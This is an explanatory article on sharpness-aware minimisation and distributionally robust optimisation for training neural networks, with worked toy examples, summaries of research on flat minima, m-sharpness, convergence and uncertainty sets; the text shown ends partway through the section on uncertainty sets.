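# Sharpness-aware minimisation and distributionally robust optimisation: robustness to changes in the weights and in the data

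## Training loss, unseen data and worst-case training

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) are methods of training machine-learning models, mainly neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make small errors on a fixed set of examples. SAM also requires the errors to stay small when the model's weights change slightly in the most damaging direction, while DRO requires them to stay small when the mix of examples changes in the most damaging way. People use both methods to get models that work on data outside the training set.

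Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced SAM at Google in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) and tested it mainly on image classifiers. DRO is older and comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

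### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its weights; $w$ stands for the whole list of them. The network takes an input $x$, say a photograph, and returns a prediction. A loss function compares the prediction with the correct answer $y$, the label, and returns a number $\ell(w; x, y)$, the per-example loss, which is small when the prediction is good. The training loss is the average over the $n$ training examples:

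$$L(w)=\frac{\ell(w;x_1,y_1)+\ell(w;x_2,y_2)+\dots+\ell(w;x_n,y_n)}{n}.$$

This average is also called the empirical risk, and choosing $w$ to minimise it is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way of training.

A user of the model cares about a different quantity, the population loss, $L_P(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(w; x, y)]$. This is the expected loss on a fresh example from the source $P$ that produced the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has $P$, only a sample from it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, write the population loss as the training loss plus the gap between the two. That is true by definition, but it divides the work usefully: an optimisation procedure can drive the training loss down, and something else has to keep the gap small. (A small gap is worth little by itself. A model that answers 0 to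 every question does about equally badly on old data and new.)

The optimisation procedure is nearly always some form of gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists, for each weight, how fast the training loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight the opposite way,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For large models, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

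A model with two weights can illustrate this. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its loss is the squared error. The two training examples are A, with input (1, 1) and label 1, and B, with input (2, 2) and label 2. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 0 for both examples, so their losses are 1 and 4, and the training loss, their mean, is 2.5. The gradient is −5 in each weight, so one gradient descent step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves both weights to 0.5. The predictions are then exactly 1 and 2, and the training loss is zero.

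### Many exact fits

The final weights depend on the starting weights. The same step leads from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, 0) and from (−1, 1) to (−0.5, 1.5). The training loss is zero at all these end points because both examples have $x_1 = x_2$, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights.

Suppose that in the source the label always equals $x_1$ and the inputs (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 0) are equally common, but the training sample happened to include only the first two. The population loss is then 0 at weights (1, 0), about 0.31 at (0.5, 0.5) and about 2.81 at (−0.5, 1.5), although the training loss is the same at all three.

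In the toy case the freedom comes from two examples that are multiples of each other. Large networks have it because they are overparameterised, with more weights than training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, point out that a linear model with more weights than examples can fit any labels exactly in infinitely many ways, provided the examples are linearly independent. They also prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each.

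Their experiments showed that ordinary training finds such fits easily. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true labels, without any deliberate safeguards against overfitting, also reached 100% in training and got 85.75% of the test images right. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether a network will do well on unseen images.

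Some of the weight settings that fit the training data exactly compute the same function, so the choice between them doesn't affect test error. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that adding one neuron per layer to a network just large enough to fit the data exactly joins all the equivalent copies produced by such swaps into a single connected set of zero loss.

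The problem arises because different weight settings can compute different functions that agree on the training examples. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty networks from different random starts on the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they increasingly disagreed, each with growing confidence. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on both. The disagreement is not very surprising, since random labels leave nothing to learn about unseen images, but it shows that an exact fit to the training data does little by itself to determine a network's predictions on other images.

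A cleaner test is to keep the true labels and change only the starting weights. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained a ResNet18 image network on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD. From a random start, it reached 100% training accuracy and 84.8% test accuracy. They repeated the training from weights that had memorised random labels for altered copies of the same images. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 56.0%. The weights moved a relative distance of only about 0.2 from this second starting point, compared with 0.95 from the random one.

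Two common safeguards, a penalty on large weights and data augmentation (here, randomly cropping and flipping the training images), nearly closed the gap. With both, the figures were 94.7% from the random start and 94.2% from the bad one.

That experiment used a starting point chosen to produce a bad fit, but bad fits can also arise without one. In *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* (2021), runs with different learning rates and random starts all reached zero training loss but had very different test errors, although the runs shown were picked for the contrast. Martinetz and Martinetz (2022), in *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?*, prove that under certain conditions the share of exact fits with a high true error shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. That would help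 to explain why ordinary training does as well as it does. But their proof concerns the share among all exact fits, while the result of Liu and colleagues depends on which one a given training run reaches.

So the training procedure partly determines which exact fit is reached. In the linear case, SGD started from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights, as it did above at (0.5, 0.5). But smaller weights do not reliably mean lower test error. When Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a method of this kind, a preprocessing step halved the test error but raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390. In the toy model, too, the exact fit with the smallest weights is not the best one.

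### Another sample, or another source

A model can have a higher loss on new data than on its training data, even when both come from the same source. If the weights are fixed in advance, the average loss over $n$ independent examples typically differs from the population loss by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Training chooses the weights to fit those examples, so this estimate need not hold, and the training loss tends to be lower than the population loss. The usual check is to measure the loss on a test set that played no part in training.

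A distribution shift is a different failure, in which the source of the data has changed and more data from the old source may not help. The two failures are easy to confuse. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues showed how to separate them in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for the larger image collection ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

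A shift in the data explains the ImageNet drop, as the new images were slightly harder despite the team's care. Sampling error is too small to explain it, at about one point for 10,000 new images. Years of tuning models on the old test sets don't explain it either, because the most recent models would then have lost the most, and they lost less than the older ones.

Shifts in practical use can be much larger. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts from real applications and measured how well models trained by ERM performed. In some, the test data come from places absent from the training data. A model for detecting tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate on new slides from its training hospitals but 70.3% accurate at another hospital. In others, all the groups are present in training but their proportions change, and the benchmark measures accuracy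 on the group where the model does worst. A classifier of toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on its worst demographic group.

The hospital figure may overstate the effect, since the slides at the new hospital could be harder to classify. A satellite-image task in the same collection allows a fairer comparison because it uses one fixed set of test images. Accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% when the training data included images from the test period and 32.3% when they did not. Koh and colleagues chose their datasets because the drops were large, and left out others in which a real shift did little harm, so their results show how bad a shift can be but don't measure the typical drop.

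### Training against a worst case

SAM and DRO both replace the training loss with the outcome of a contest. Let $u$ be something that could go wrong, $U$ the set of things that the designer wants to guard against, and $F(w, u)$ the loss when the weights are $w$ and $u$ happens. The min-max form is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{u \in U}\ F(w, u).$$

The inner maximum is usually described as the move of an adversary who sees the weights and then picks the $u$ in the permitted set that makes the loss largest. Training looks for the weights that make this largest loss as small as possible. The adversary is a metaphor for a second optimisation problem inside the main one.

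Kuhn and colleagues describe how this pattern grew out of older ones. Minimising an expected loss requires a known probability distribution, and decisions tuned to a slightly wrong distribution can turn out badly. Robust optimisation, which A. L. Soyster proposed in 1973, drops probabilities and guards against every value in a set, which can make it far too cautious. DRO lies between the two. It keeps the expected loss but lets the adversary choose the distribution from a set of plausible ones. In every version, the permitted set has to be large enough to give real protection, but not so large that the model sacrifices ordinary performance to prepare for things that never happen.

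With SAM on the left and DRO on the right, the two objectives are

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon) \qquad\qquad \min_{w}\ \max_{Q:\ D(Q,\hat P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(w; x, y)].$$

SAM's adversary can add any vector $\epsilon$ of length at most $\rho$, the weight radius, to the weights, but it cannot change the data. DRO's adversary leaves the weights fixed and replaces the training distribution $\hat P$, in which each example counts equally, with any distribution $Q$ that differs from it by at most $r$ under $D$, a measure of the difference between distributions. These distributions form the uncertainty set. In the most common versions, the adversary can only change how much each existing example counts; other choices of $D$ let it alter the examples themselves. If $\rho$ or $r$ is zero, the corresponding objective is plain ERM.

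SAM approximates its inner maximum with one extra gradient computation per step, and the usual forms of DRO in effect give high-loss examples more weight.

In the two-weight model, the training loss at weights (0, 0) is 2.5. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM's adversary lowers each weight by about 0.07, which raises the loss to 3.26. If $r$ is large enough, DRO's adversary can leave the weights unchanged and raise the loss to 3.25 by making example B count for three quarters of the total.

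At (0.5, 0.5) the model fits both examples, so reweighting them leaves the loss at zero. Moving the model's weights raises the loss to 0.05, as it does at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1.5), so in this model neither objective is lower at the good fit than at the bad ones. This happens because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a linear model's loss has the same curvature at every exact fit. In deep networks the curvature can differ between fits, and SAM depends on that difference.

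The case for using DRO against distribution shift is fairly direct, since the mix of data can change after training. The case for SAM is less obvious, because people rarely perturb the weights of a finished model. Robustness to such changes is of interest mainly because weights with low loss all around them may also do well on unseen data.

*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) introduces a DRO method called RGD. It describes RGD and SAM as "orthogonal", because SAM is robust to changes in the weights and RGD to changes in the data distribution, and it suggests combining them. The formulas do differ in this way, but they may still lead to much the same models, because reweighting the data changes which weights the model ends up with, and changing the weights changes the loss on every example. Neither formula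 guarantees a lower error on unseen data, whether from the original source or a new one. If each method does help by itself, the gains might add up when the two are combined, or both methods might be producing the same gain.

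## Sharpness and how SAM lowers it

The sharpness of the training loss at weights $w$ is the most that the loss can rise when the weights move a distance of at most $\rho$:

$$S_\rho(w)=\max_{\lVert \epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)-L(w).$$

SAM minimises the highest loss within that distance, which equals $L(w)+S_\rho(w)$, the training loss plus the sharpness. Lowering one term can raise the other. Suppose a model has a single weight and its training loss has two minima. Close to a minimum, a move of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 c\,\epsilon^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. Let the first minimum have loss 0 and curvature 100, and the second have loss 0.1 and curvature 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, the highest loss is about ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 near the first minimum and 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.105 near the second. ERM would therefore lead to the first minimum and SAM to the second.

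Which minimum has the lower SAM objective depends on $\rho$ and on the scale of the weights, since rescaling the weights changes the curvature. When $\rho$ is below about 0.045, the first minimum has the lower SAM objective too, so $\rho$ in effect sets how much training loss to give up for flatness.

The idea is much older than SAM. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed searching for flat minima in 1995 and published a way of penalising sharpness in 1997. They reasoned, much as in data compression, that weights in a flat region need few digits of precision, so the model has a short description. In 2016 Keskar and colleagues reported that larger training batches were associated with sharper minima and higher error on new data. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues compared 40 measures of model complexity and found that one based on sharpness correlated best with generalisation. Foret and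 colleagues note that existing sharpness measures were difficult to compute and differentiate, and they designed SAM to need only gradients. Other groups published almost the same update at about the same time, one of them for a different purpose.

### From the objective to an update rule

A large network has millions of weights, so finding the exact worst perturbation at every training step is out of the question. Foret and colleagues approximate it. For a small $\epsilon$ the loss is nearly linear,

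$$L(w+\epsilon)\approx L(w)+\epsilon^\top\nabla L(w),$$

and among all vectors of length at most $\rho$, the one that makes the right-hand side largest points along the gradient and uses the full length:

$$\hat\epsilon(w)=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}.$$

Training now has to lower $L(w+\hat\epsilon(w))$. The chain rule gives its gradient as

$$\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)+\left(\frac{d\hat\epsilon}{dw}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon),$$

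where the second term appears because $\hat\epsilon$ itself changes when $w$ changes. That term involves second derivatives of the loss. Software can compute it without much trouble, but Foret and colleagues drop it to save time. One SAM step is then:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the gradient of its loss at the current weights.
2. Rescale that gradient to length $\rho$ and add it to the weights.
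3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at these perturbed weights.
4. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary gradient step from there, using the gradient from step 3.

For example, the two-weight loss $L=\tfrac12(4a^2+b^2)$ has four times as much curvature along $a$ as along $b$, and its gradient is $(4a,\,b)$. At the point (1, 1), the loss is 2.5 and the gradient is (4, 1), with length 4.123. With $\rho=0.1$, SAM perturbs the weights by (0.097, 0.024). The table compares one SAM step with one plain gradient descent step, both with step size 0.1.

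| | Gradient descent | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gradient comes from | (1, 1) | (1.097, 1.024) |
| Gradient | (4, 1) | (4.388, 1.024) |
| New weights | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.561, 0.898) |
| New training loss | 1.125 | 1.033 |

SAM's loss is lower here only because its step is longer. The direction of the extra movement matters more. SAM enlarges the gradient component along the steep weight $a$ by 9.7% and the component along $b$ by 2.4%, exactly in proportion to the two curvatures. The term that SAM drops would have changed each component by less than 0.002.

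The dropped term grows as the gradient shrinks, so it matters most near the end of training. Foret and colleagues trained an image network with and without it. The two updates were almost parallel during the first half of training, then pointed in increasingly different directions as the model converged. The version without the term takes less computation and reached the lower test error, which Foret and colleagues could not explain.

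SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one, and the second cannot start until the first is finished, so each step takes about twice as long as a gradient descent step. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also trained the models without SAM for twice as many passes over the data and kept the better of the two results.

### What the objective penalises

Keeping one more term in the approximation shows what sharpness consists of. The Hessian $H(w)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the number $v^\top Hv$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_1$, is the greatest curvature in any direction, and the top eigenvector is the direction that has it. In the two-weight example the largest eigenvalue is 4 and the top eigenvector lies along $a$. For small $\rho$,

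$$S_\rho(w)\approx\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\left(\epsilon^\top\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top H(w)\,\epsilon\right).$$

Away from a minimum the first term dominates, and the sharpness is roughly $\rho\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the sharpness is $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_1$. In the example, the sharpness at (1, 1) is 0.431, of which 0.412 comes from the gradient term. At the minimum (0, 0) it is 0.02, all from the curvature.

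Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, regard this as a flaw in SAM. They argue that flatness is a matter of curvature, yet for most of training SAM mainly penalises the length of the gradient, and curvature becomes comparable only late, when gradients are small. Their criticism has some force, because the gradient is zero at both sharp and flat minima, so a penalty on its length cannot distinguish them. Their method, LE-SAM, sets a budget for the first-order rise in loss and divides it by the length of the gradient to get the radius. The first-order term is then constant, which leaves only curvature to minimise. The radius grows quickly as training proceeds. In the example, a budget that gives a radius of 0.1 at (1, 1) gives 1.0 at (0.1, 0.1). LE-SAM therefore also caps the radius and shrinks the budget to zero towards the end of training.

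SAM ends at flatter minima than training without it, by the usual measure of the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 both ways and estimated this eigenvalue at about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. With $\rho=0.05$, a common setting, these values give a sharpness of 0.03 and 0.00125 respectively. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth largest, another common indicator of sharpness, also fell from as much as 11.4 to 2.6.

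SAM lowers sharpness much more in some networks than in others. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Deep Neural Network Generalization Using m-Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the largest eigenvalue after training on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. SAM lowered it from 92 to 30 for a wide residual network, but only from 26 to 21 for a ResNet50.

### Moving along a valley of minima

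It is not obvious why SAM lowers curvature, because its update does not measure curvature and, as the previous section showed, an overparameterised model has a connected set of exact fits where ordinary training can stop. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, illustrate how SAM differs from gradient descent on the function $(xy-1)^2$, whose minima form a curved valley where $xy=1$. On the valley floor, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $2(x^2+y^2)$, which is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and falls to 4 at (1, 1), the flattest point. Gradient descent stops soon after it reaches the floor, while SAM continues along the floor towards (1, 1).

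Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that this happens generally when SAM uses the full training set at each step and the minima form a smooth connected set. In the first phase SAM behaves like gradient descent and approaches the minima. It cannot come to rest there, because it always takes its gradient a distance $\rho$ from the current weights. On the loss $\tfrac12(4a^2+b^2)$ it eventually jumps between $a=0.025$ and $a=-0.025$. At $a=0.025$ it computes the gradient at 0.125, which is 0.5, and the resulting update moves $a$ by 0.05 to $-0.025$. Wen and colleagues prove that from almost every starting point the jumps line up with the steepest direction. The distance of the weights from the minimum settles at $\eta\rho\lambda_1/(2-\eta\lambda_1)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and each jump is twice as long as that.

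This alignment causes the second phase. A point at distance $\rho$ from the floor in the steepest direction has a loss of about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_1$. If the valley gets less steep further along, the gradient at that point has a small component along the floor. As SAM jumps from side to side, the large components across the valley cancel and the small ones add up, so SAM slowly moves to where $\lambda_1$ is lower. The number of steps this takes is proportional to $1/(\eta\rho^2)$, which is 4,000 for $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.05$.

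Surprisingly, the result depends on omitting the term that Foret and colleagues dropped. Minimising the loss at the perturbed point exactly has a different effect. In the two-weight example, the gradient at (0, 0.01) points along the gentle direction, and the loss at the perturbed point is only 0.006. At (0.01, 0), the gradient points along the steep direction and that loss is 0.024. Exact minimisation therefore moves the weights to where the ascent step follows the gentle direction, and Wen and colleagues prove that among minima it favours those with the lowest *smallest* non-zero eigenvalue. They confirmed this on a loss with four weights, where two weights set the position along a valley and the other two move across it, one in a steep direction and one in a gentle direction. SAM reached the position where the steep direction was least steep, while gradient descent on the exact version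 reached the position where the gentle direction was least steep.

That may be why keeping the dropped term raised the test error in Foret and colleagues' experiment, though they used small batches and the proof assumes the full training set. Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, object that the proof lets $\rho$ go to zero, while in practice $\rho$ is about 0.05. The proof also requires $\rho$ to be much smaller than the step size. This condition fails near the end of common training schedules, which lower the step size almost to zero and keep $\rho$ fixed. The proof identifies a plausible mechanism that agrees with the measured eigenvalues, but it doesn't cover the way people train real networks.

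### Separate perturbations for small groups of examples

SAM's objective concerns the whole training set, and so does the generalisation bound that motivated it. In practice each step uses one batch, and when several processors share a batch, each computes its own perturbation from its own share. Foret and colleagues found that this shortcut works better than the original. They define $m$-sharpness by splitting the training set into disjoint groups $G_1, G_2, \dots$ of $m$ examples each and letting every group have its own worst perturbation:

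$$\frac{m}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/m}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon_j\rVert\le\rho}\ \frac1m\sum_{i\in G_j}\ell(w+\epsilon_j;x_i,y_i).$$

With $m=n$ this is SAM's original objective. With $m=1$, known as 1-SAM, each example has its own perturbation. When Foret and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $m$, smaller values tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured with smaller $m$ was also a better predictor of how far a model's performance would drop on new data. Perturbations computed on the full training set bring little or no improvement over ordinary training.

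The bound cannot explain this. The average of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the average, so a bound that holds for the original objective also holds, more loosely, for the $m$-sharpness version. If the tightness of the bound mattered most, $m=n$ would be best. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed several explanations in 2022, but their experiments ruled them out.

*Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Luo, Harandi and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect to differences between examples' gradients. Suppose a model has one weight and two examples whose loss gradients are 3 and −3. The average gradient is zero, so to first order a shared perturbation cannot raise the average loss. Separate perturbations of size $\rho$ can move the weight up for one example and down for the other, which raises each loss by about $3\rho$. Gradients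 tend to cancel less when fewer examples share a perturbation.

They make this precise for a simplified SAM that perturbs the weights by $\rho$ times the gradient, without rescaling it to a fixed length. On average, and for small $\eta$ and $\rho$, this method follows the gradient of

$$L(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2+\frac{\rho}{2m}\operatorname{tr}V(w),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}V(w)$ is the variance of the per-example gradients, added up over all the weights. The factor $1/m$ appears because the average of $m$ random gradients has $1/m$ of the variance of one. Going from groups of 128 to groups of 16 therefore makes the variance penalty eight times as strong. With a full-set perturbation the last term is missing. For ordinary SAM, which does rescale, no such simple formula exists, but the pattern is the same.

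This penalty is closely related to flatness. Near a minimum, for the losses that classifiers commonly use, the variance matrix is approximately equal to the Hessian, so penalising its trace approximately penalises the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Wen and colleagues prove that SAM with batches of one example also lowers this sum, whereas full-set SAM lowers only the largest eigenvalue. The sum determines the average rise in loss over random directions. The proof of the generalisation bound uses this average, then loosens it to the worst case.

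Experiments by Luo and colleagues support this account. When training started from a deliberately bad minimum, with a step size too small for SGD to escape easily, runs with smaller $m$ escaped sooner and their gradient variance fell further. Luo and colleagues also built RW-SAM, a variant that still computes one perturbation per batch but gives more weight to examples with larger gradients. RW-SAM matched the accuracy of SAM with groups of 64. It took about a sixth longer to train than plain SAM, whereas using the groups nearly doubled the training time. At the end of training, the total gradient variance was 572 for SGD, 198 for SAM and 178 for RW-SAM.

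Behdin and colleagues found, however, that smaller parts help only up to a point. When they split batches of 512 examples, accuracy rose up to about 32 parts, of 16 examples each, and then levelled off or fell. (They write $m$ for the number of parts, whereas here it is the number of examples in each part.) On large networks, splitting the batch took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary SAM, a smaller increase than Luo and colleagues measured. The extra time disappears when each part already sits on its own processor, because the processors then don't need to exchange anything before the second gradient. The finer split also lowered the largest eigenvalue further, from 30 to 17 on the wide residual network and from 21 to 18 on the ResNet50.

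*VASSO* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the objective depends on how the examples are grouped, unless $m=1$ or $m=n$. If four examples have gradients 3, −3, 3 and −3, pairing opposites gives a first-order sharpness of zero and pairing equals gives $3\rho$. *VASSO* also treats small-batch noise as a defect. It simulated 100 perturbations from a fixed gradient plus random noise, and when the noise was strong, the perturbations pointed in all directions and hardly reflected the true gradient.

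That seems to conflict with the finding that removing the noise removes the gain. A noisy perturbation can estimate the full-set worst case poorly and still be useful, if that worst case is not what matters for new data. The evidence on $m$ supports this, although the flattening at 16 examples suggests that at some point the noise begins to hurt.

### How close one ascent step comes to the worst case

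A single ascent step finds the exact worst point if the loss is linear within the radius. At (1, 1) in the two-weight example, the step reaches a loss of 2.9314, and the true maximum within distance 0.1 is 2.9315. At (0, 0.01), close to the minimum, it reaches only 0.006, compared with a true maximum of 0.020, because the gradient there points along the gentle direction. Once SAM is jumping along $a$, the step is exact again. The size of the error in training therefore depends on whether the gradient has lined up with the steepest direction.

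Foret and colleagues tested this by replacing the single step with several smaller ones. For most of training one step was enough, but near convergence more steps found points with higher loss. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the perturbation raised the training error by 0.17 percentage points with one step and by 2.26 with five, yet the test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, several steps lowered it slightly, from 16.72% to about 16.6%.

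Since each of those sharpness figures comes from a different search procedure, Tiwary and Aananth repeated the CIFAR-10 test and measured every model with the same single ascent step. Models trained with one ascent step were then the flattest, with a sharpness of 0.0048 against 0.0081 to 0.0096 for the others. However, the margins of error were around 0.003, and the test measured the same quantity that one-step training minimises. The result is therefore weak evidence that more steps do harm, but better evidence that they do not help.

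Tiwary and Aananth also tried perturbing the weights by a vector of length $\rho$ in a random direction. This gave 96.9% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, about halfway between 96.5% for SGD and 97.3% for SAM, though they took the SGD and SAM figures from Foret and colleagues' paper and did not rerun those methods. A random direction raises the loss much less than the worst direction does, because the loss of a large network is nearly flat in most directions. If a random perturbation brings half the gain, SAM's search for the worst case probably doesn't explain all of its gain.

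Work from 2026 nevertheless tries to make the search more accurate. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) restates the inner problem with curvature included, as the maximisation of $\epsilon^\top g+\tfrac12\epsilon^\top H\epsilon$ over vectors of length at most $\rho$, where $g$ is the gradient. Optimisation theory calls this a trust-region problem. Its solution leans away from the gradient towards steep directions. When $\rho$ is small compared with the length of the gradient, it points approximately along

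$$g+\frac{\rho}{\lVert g\rVert}Hg,$$

which is also, to the same accuracy, the gradient at SAM's perturbed point. The second gradient that SAM computes is therefore a better guide to the worst direction than the first. In the worked step, the gradient at (1, 1) makes an angle of 14.0° with the $a$ axis, while the true worst direction and the gradient at the perturbed point both make an angle of 13.1°.

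Chen and Zhou (2026) note in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another, which does not in general lower the worst nearby loss. They argue that SAM works because this gradient points from the current weights towards nearby weights with high loss, so stepping the opposite way moves away from them. Plots of the loss around a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100 support this explanation, but they also show that the direction is often inaccurate and that its quality varies during training. Chen and Zhou's simulations suggest that extra ascent steps help less than expected because the ascent path curves, and the gradient at its end can point in an unhelpful direction when SAM applies it at the starting weights.

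Chen and Zhou's remedy, XSAM, measures the loss in several directions within the plane that contains the ascent direction and the gradient at the ascent point, to find the direction with the highest loss. This direction changes slowly, so XSAM repeats the search only occasionally. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 2.39 hours with XSAM and 2.35 with SAM, and Chen and Zhou report better accuracy than SAM throughout.

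Two other methods use the top eigenvector of the Hessian directly. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) adds an estimate of it to the perturbation, and *X-SAM* (2026), which is a different method from XSAM, uses it to correct the gradient. *X-SAM* also identifies a second source of error besides the linear approximation, which is using a batch's gradient in place of the full gradient. Much of SAM's benefit seems to come from this substitution, so solving the original problem more accurately would not necessarily give a better model.

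### What convergence proofs guarantee

On a smooth loss, gradient descent with a suitable step size brings the gradient to zero. SAM with a constant $\rho$ may not, as in the earlier case where it kept jumping between 0.025 and −0.025. Some earlier proofs that SAM converges avoided this problem by letting $\rho$ shrink during training. Others left out the step that rescales the gradient to a fixed length, so the perturbation shrank to zero along with the gradient. Si and Yun analysed the version that people use, which keeps $\rho$ constant and rescales the gradient.

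Si and Yun assume that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, which limits the curvature to $\beta$. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with curvature always above some positive constant, full-set SAM can still come as close to the minimum as one likes. With a suitable step size that shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows, the lowest loss it reaches exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $1/T^2$. For general smooth losses, which include those of many neural networks, the proof guarantees only that the average squared length of the gradient falls to $\beta^2\rho^2$. With random batches, an error of order $\rho^2$ remains even for strongly convex losses. Si and Yun construct examples in which SAM never gets below such an error, so a better proof cannot remove it.

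Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, show the limit in its simplest form. On a one-weight loss with constant curvature $\beta$ and step size $1/\beta$, the length of the loss gradient at SAM's weights settles at exactly $\beta\rho$. The two-weight example has $\beta=4$ and $\rho=0.1$, so the gradient length would settle at 0.4 with a step size of 0.25. It settles at 0.1 instead because the example uses a step size of 0.1.

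Their remedy is to clip the radius, so that it stays at $\rho$ while the gradient is large and shrinks in proportion to the gradient once it is small. They tested a clipped variant of SAM on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley. Gradient descent reached their target after 87,228 gradient evaluations, and the clipped method took 174,433, almost exactly twice as many. Ordinary SAM had not reached it after 800,001.

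Oikonomou and Loizou (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, reach a similar conclusion for random batches under weaker assumptions. Earlier proofs required the noise in the batch gradients to have bounded variance everywhere, while theirs lets the noise grow with the loss and the gradient. They consider losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, meaning that the gradient is large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. With constant step size and $\rho$, SAM quickly brings the loss close to its minimum, but only to within a fixed distance. If both shrink at suitable rates, the excess loss falls to zero like $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

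Shrinking $\rho$ to zero to get exact convergence weakens SAM's drift towards flatter minima, because the drift depends on the perturbation and a SAM step with a vanishing $\rho$ is just a gradient step. In Si and Yun's runs on $(xy-1)^2$, the version of SAM without rescaling, whose perturbation shrinks to zero near the minima, stopped at a nearby minimum, much as gradient descent did. For a network whose training loss only has to be low, a small leftover gradient may be a reasonable trade for a flatter minimum, provided that flatness is useful.

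## Robustness over the data distribution

How well DRO protects a model depends on which data distributions are in its uncertainty set. In most versions, these distributions differ only in the weight they give each training example.

Let $q_i$ be the share of example $i$, where the shares are never negative and add up to 1, and let $\ell_i$ be its loss at the current weights. ERM gives every example the share $1/n$. DRO's adversary picks the permitted shares that maximise $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$.

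Four training examples are enough to compare the choices. Three are easy and have a loss of 0.1 each, and one is hard and has a loss of 2.1, so the average training loss is 0.6.

### The main uncertainty sets

Early DRO, like Scarf's newsvendor study, considered all distributions with a given mean and variance. These distributions can be very different, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that the set always includes some that are implausible given the data. Much of the later work instead uses a ball of radius $r$ around the training distribution.

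The Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball measures the difference by

$$\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\le r.$$

The left-hand side is 0 when all shares are equal and $\log n$ when one example has everything. The chi-squared ball uses squared deviations instead:

$$\frac1n\sum_i(nq_i-1)^2\le r.$$

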